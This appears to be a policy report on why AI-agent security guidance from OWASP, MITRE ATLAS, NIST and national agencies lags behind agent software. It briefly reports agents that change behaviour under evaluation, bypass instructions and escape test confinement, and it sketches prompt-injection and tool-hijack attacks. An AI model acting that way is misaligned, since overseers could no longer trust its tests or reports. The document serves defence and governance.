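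ATLAS had the shortest delay, for OpenClaw. It also has the only gap that may never close, because accidents are outside its scope. OWASP was early partly because it writes broad entries. Its Excessive Agency entry had covered harmful accidents since 2023, and its agentic list covered malicious skills before anyone had found one in OpenClaw's store. NIST was last on every development that all three bodies published something about, and two of its three dates are for texts that only touch on the subject.

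| Development | Release | First serious incident or demonstration | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins | March 2023 | May 2023 | 3 months (August 2023) | 5 months (October 2023) | 8 months (January 2024), for the attack but not plugins |
| MCP | November 2024 | April 2025 | Same month for a worked example; 8 months for the Top 10 (December 2025) | 9 months (January 2026) | 10 months (February 2026), in a concept paper |
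| OpenClaw | November 2025 | February 2026 | No delay, through general entries from December 2025 | Same month (February 2026) | Nothing specific after 10 months |
| Harm without an attacker | None | July 2025 | 5 months (December 2025), with a general entry since 2023 | No entry after 17 months | 15 months (October 2026) |

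## Why the guidance ages and what slows it

The delays in these four cases ranged from zero to 15 months, and agent software changes much faster. OWASP tracked 53 agent projects for its June 2026 report. Seven released a new version at least once a day, according to Help Net Security, and the fastest, trycua/cua, averaged one every eight hours. At that rate, a project would release about 1,900 versions in the 21 months between the second and third editions of OWASP's LLM list.

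Known flaws accumulate too. The five projects with the most security advisories had 118 in total, nearly half of them for n8n. Vulnerability databases track individual flaws, which a list of ten risks can't keep up with, and most new versions don't create a new kind of attack. The pace of releases is a bigger problem for safeguards that involve checking each version. A team that vets every release of trycua/cua before installing it has to vet three a day. If it vets one a month instead, it may go without security fixes for weeks.

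Guidance falls behind for five likely reasons: consultation takes months, some bodies wait for evidence, entries are named after short-lived products, documents cite old editions of each other, and models gain abilities that undermine the advice. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

### Consultation

NIST has the most formal public consultation of the three bodies, and it was the last to write about each development that all three covered. Its comment periods are fairly short, but the work afterwards takes longer. CAISI's request for information on agent security was open for about two months. NIST took almost nine months to go from its concept paper on agent identity to ten principles, and it had more than 600 responses to consider.

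Some of the delay comes from how NIST schedules its work rather than from comments. It chose to write its overlay for agents last and made the timetable depend on having enough resources. But NIST can also move quickly, as when it published practices for uninstructed agents with the NSA and CISA less than three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

OWASP also relies on consensus, yet its guidance was often early. One difference is that organisations don't fail audits because OWASP moves a risk up its list, but they may have to buy software or change their procedures to meet a new NIST control. NIST therefore has more reason to check beforehand whether a control is practical. Consultation explains part of NIST's delay, but priorities and staffing probably explain at least as much.

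### Waiting for evidence

MITRE adds a technique to ATLAS only after someone has shown that it works. This requirement delayed the OpenClaw additions by only days. It also doesn't explain why MITRE took 32 months to add Escape to Host, because researchers had already demonstrated that technique.

A shortage of people to write entries is a better explanation. According to Cunningham and Dotter, ATLAS grew much faster once companies were contributing through MITRE's Secure AI project, which also made it easier for outsiders to propose techniques and case studies. The shortage is a sixth cause, and it may matter more than the rule.

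The rule does explain why ATLAS lacks some threats that OWASP covers, such as the abuse of trust between agents. OWASP's experience suggests that waiting for evidence can delay useful warnings. Its agentic Top 10 named incidents for only six entries in December 2025, but by June 2026 OWASP had evidence for nearly every category. Readers who acted on the list in December had up to six months to prepare for the remaining threats before that evidence appeared.

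This test favours OWASP, though, because OWASP judged its own predictions and its categories are broad enough to fit many different incidents. A body that lists threats because they are plausible will also list some that never happen, and companies may spend money defending against them.

### Names taken from products

OWASP's plugin entry and ATLAS's plugin technique both outlasted ChatGPT's plugins. Most of the advice remained valid under other headings, so the main problem was that it became harder to find. The US government recently caused the same problem by replacing "AI" with "SI", even though the technology hadn't changed. A search for "AI agents" can now miss new federal documents about them.

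Controls named after a product can also stay in force long after most people have stopped using it. Australia's Information Security Manual, a government catalogue of controls, still had rules for sending faxes and sanitising fax machines in 2025. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025) records that five of them were removed and that a new one against using fax at all was added. An outdated control does little harm, but somebody still has to check it at every audit.

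A more serious problem arises when the risk comes from how a product is used. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a vulnerability within 24 hours if attackers are actively exploiting it. Constantin points out that the act covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. Suppose a company gives a well-made email agent access to its payroll, and an attacker uses that access. The agent may have no flaw for its manufacturer to report, because the company made the mistake when it set the permissions.

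### References to old editions

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It cites the 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM list, which was current until OWASP replaced it that August.

The agencies also wrote that this list and ATLAS "focus on LLM vulnerabilities" and so might not cover some attacks unique to agents. This was already out of date, because MITRE had added a set of techniques against agents in September 2025 and OWASP had published its agentic Top 10 that December. The agencies' list of further reading includes the agentic Top 10, but someone who read only the main text could conclude that no such list existed.

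Elsewhere, the document advises teams to model threats with up-to-date taxonomies from OWASP and MITRE, and links to both projects' home pages without naming an edition. Those links still lead to current material, so an old reference is usually a small obstacle for a human reader.

An old reference matters more when other work depends on the cited edition. Nguyen and colleagues scored ATLAS but cite a release that predates Zenity's techniques, and NIST's outline for its overlays relies on a taxonomy that NIST is already revising. Old references can pass the original delay on to documents that are otherwise new, though they don't cause it.

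### Assumptions that stop being true

Some advice fails because models no longer behave as its writers expected. For instance, testing an agent before release relies on the agent behaving the same way in use. The six agencies warn that LLM agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation and may even bypass system-level instructions to reach a goal. Even a recent good result is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in use.

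The incidents of 2026 also cast doubt on the assumptions that a test environment will confine a model and that a monitor can rely on what the model writes.

The agencies suggest varying the conditions of a test, including its timing and whether other agents are present, and using several independent monitors to compare an agent's reports with the system's logs. These measures make misleading behaviour easier to detect, but they can't prove that an agent would behave the same way outside the test. The agencies therefore recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In their introduction, however, they note that agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence and critical infrastructure, so this advice was already behind common practice when they published it.

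Guidance doesn't always fail because models have become stronger. The early hope that careful developers could avoid prompt injection was wrong even for the models of 2023. But new model abilities cause the most troublesome kind of ageing, because the document doesn't look out of date. A control can stop working while its name and number stay the same, and an auditor can still confirm that it is in place.

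### Editions fixed in law and contract

People often hear about a new edition quickly. The OWASP GenAI Security Project counted more than 10,000 downloads of its 2026 LLM list in the first 48 hours. But an old edition can stay in use if a law or contract names it.

US federal agencies can make an outside publication binding by referring to it in a regulation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits such a reference to the approved edition, so later editions don't apply until the agency changes the regulation.

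Defence contracts show how long this can last. NIST's SP 800-171 sets out how contractors should protect sensitive government information on their systems. As NIST prepared Revision 3 in 2024, the Pentagon told its contracting officers to keep using Revision 2. Crowell & Moring's *"Miss Me with Rev. 3," Says DoD* quotes the Pentagon as wanting to give industry time for "a more deliberate transition".

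NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024. *Additional Analysis on DoD's Final Rule*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that contractors' audits still use the 110 requirements of Revision 2, but that contractors should also understand Revision 3. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase of its certification programme. Kiteworks' *CMMC Phase 2 Pause* reports that the suspension memo still required Revision 2, 26 months after NIST had replaced it.

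Contracts have good reason to fix an edition of SP 800-171, because a contractor that has spent a year preparing for an audit needs the requirements to stay the same until the auditor arrives. But the contractor then has to follow two editions, one to pass the audit and the other to keep up with NIST's current thinking. SP 800-171 is a general security document, but the same could happen with AI guidance if contracts fix an edition of it.

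Texas took the opposite approach in its AI law. Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) describes a defence for companies that discover a violation in one of several ways, including by substantially complying with the "latest version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile. Texas therefore doesn't have to amend the law when NIST updates the profile, but a federal agency can change what the defence requires without a vote in Texas. The wording keeps the advice current only if NIST updates the profile, and the latest version still dates from July 2024.

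Australia tried a third approach in December 2025, when the Australian Signals Directorate withdrew a control that relied on OWASP's Top 10 and added 11 of its own. The old control, in the Information Security Manual, told developers of LLM applications to mitigate the risks in the Top 10. As the directorate summarised it, the control named no edition, so the August 2026 list would have changed which risks it covered. Some of the new controls appear under headings that OWASP also uses, such as "Excessive agency" and "Unbounded consumption".

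The new controls are easier to audit. One requires limits on how often people can query a model, and another stops applications from revealing a model's exact confidence scores, which can help an attacker copy the model or find its weak points. But none of the 11 controls mentions prompt injection, the first entry on the list they replaced, although the limits on permissions would reduce the damage from it. Australia also has to keep the controls current itself, and it has done so quickly. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* describes further changes to the manual's AI advice in March and June 2026.

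### The case that the core lasts

Much of the guidance hardly needs updating. Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions of OWASP's LLM list, and the weakness that causes it remains.

The defences are even older. The six agencies base their guidance on least privilege, isolation and human oversight, and they tell organisations to manage AI within their existing security frameworks. In their example, a purchasing agent has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's permissions. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage, as they would have for an employee's account long before LLMs existed.

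The way to apply the principle did have to change. The agencies want systems to check an agent's authority at every request, because an attacker can exploit a permission that was correct when the agent started but no longer is. They also want to stop agents from changing their own privileges, and to require approval and an expiry time when agents delegate tasks. Someone who knew only the principle of least privilege might not have thought of these measures.

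*Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) compares the joint guidance with OWASP's entries. The same measures recur: a separate identity for each agent, narrow and short-lived permissions, isolation, and approval for risky actions. The two documents aren't independent, since the agencies had OWASP's list available, and Trent chose the matches. Still, a team that does these things well will have dealt with much of the list, and a new edition is unlikely to make that work useless.

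CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) makes a similar point about attackers who use software in which AI agents carry out stages of a break-in. After responding to many such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure, CISA found that this software changes the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. It recommends familiar defences, such as quick patching, phishing-resistant logins, least privilege and network segmentation.

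This is good evidence that advice on protecting ordinary networks lasts. But the evidence concerns attacks made with AI, while most OWASP and ATLAS guidance covers attacks on AI. Someone who followed every item in CISA's alert could still connect an agent to an MCP server whose tool descriptions contain hostile instructions.

An attack can also succeed simply because it moves faster than defenders can respond. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* warns that some intrusions now go from first access to data theft within minutes. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a live system offline can still take an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance, drawing partly on a briefing with more than 800 security chiefs, counts approval chains that need human sign-off among the hardest gaps to close.

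Human oversight therefore looks less durable than least privilege, at least where a person must approve each response to an attack. CISA's advice allows for this by telling organisations to decide in advance who can contain an attack and which actions they can take, and to test those actions beforehand. People still set the limits, but they don't have to agree on a response while data is leaving the network. Least privilege doesn't depend on anyone reacting, and Roth wants organisations to take it further by removing every service, add-on and long-lived password they can't justify.

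### What the remedies cost

The three bodies and the national agencies have tried several ways to keep guidance useful for longer.

| Remedy | Example | Benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly releases | MITRE ATLAS | Finished entries reach readers sooner | Teams have to review their mappings more often |
| Rapid incident reports | MITRE on OpenClaw | Users of a product get specific advice within days | The analysis relies on early reports and may date quickly |
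| Incident-weighted ranking | OWASP's 2026 LLM list | Recorded harm can correct practitioners' opinions | Risks that nobody has reported yet count for less |
| Machine-readable data | Australia's manual | Software can find and import changes | Organisations need suitable tools, and people to judge the changes |
| Principles that name no product | The May 2026 joint guidance | The advice survives changes in products | Each team has to work out the details, and auditors have less to test |

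Monthly releases move work from the publisher to the reader. Many companies map their controls and alerts to ATLAS, which had about 170 techniques and sub-techniques in May 2026. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each mapping, a full review takes about 14 hours. Repeating it after every monthly release would take 170 hours a year, compared with 57 for a quarterly review. New entries take longer than five minutes because someone has to find a control that fits and test it.

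A large company also has other documents to follow. OWASP's June report tracks 42 regulatory instruments in 10 jurisdictions, according to Help Net Security. OWASP now publishes mappings fixed to stated versions, which keep old records accurate, but someone still has to decide when to move to the next version.

Machine-readable data can reduce this work by letting software pick out the entries that have changed. Australia publishes its manual in OSCAL, a format that NIST developed for security controls. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM OSCAL* explains that organisations' systems can import each release automatically.

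Software can't easily separate important changes from trivial ones, though. In the December 2025 release, the directorate altered 54 controls to write "cyber security" as two words. A simple comparison of the old and new text would flag all 54, along with the 11 new controls on AI. The directorate also publishes a plain summary explaining each group of changes, and an analyst would probably learn more from ten minutes of reading it than from the automatic comparison.

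Rapid reports and incident data have opposite weaknesses. A rapid report can help people who are using a dangerous product today, but it may focus too much on one product because it is in the news. Incident data covers many products over a longer period, so one news story affects it less, but it takes time to collect and sort and doesn't yet include new attacks. If OWASP had relied on incidents alone, its list would have been more measurable but would have omitted prompt injection.

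Principles that name no product need the least maintenance but are the hardest to apply. "Limit privileges" will still be good advice in ten years, but an engineer has to turn it into a specific rule, such as letting the inbox agent read mail but not send it. Australia replaced one general control with 11 specific ones, which are somewhat less durable but let auditors know what to look for. A publisher can get both durability and detail by keeping the principle and its identifier unchanged while updating the examples underneath. MITRE did something similar when it renamed its plugin technique without changing its number.

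None of these remedies helps much when a model's new abilities defeat a control that everyone still trusts. Publishers could make this easier to notice by writing down what each control assumes. For human approval, for example, they could write that it works only if the reviewer has time to read each request and can see the full effect of the action. A company that moved from one agent to 1,000 would then know that it had to replace the control, even without a new edition of the guidance.
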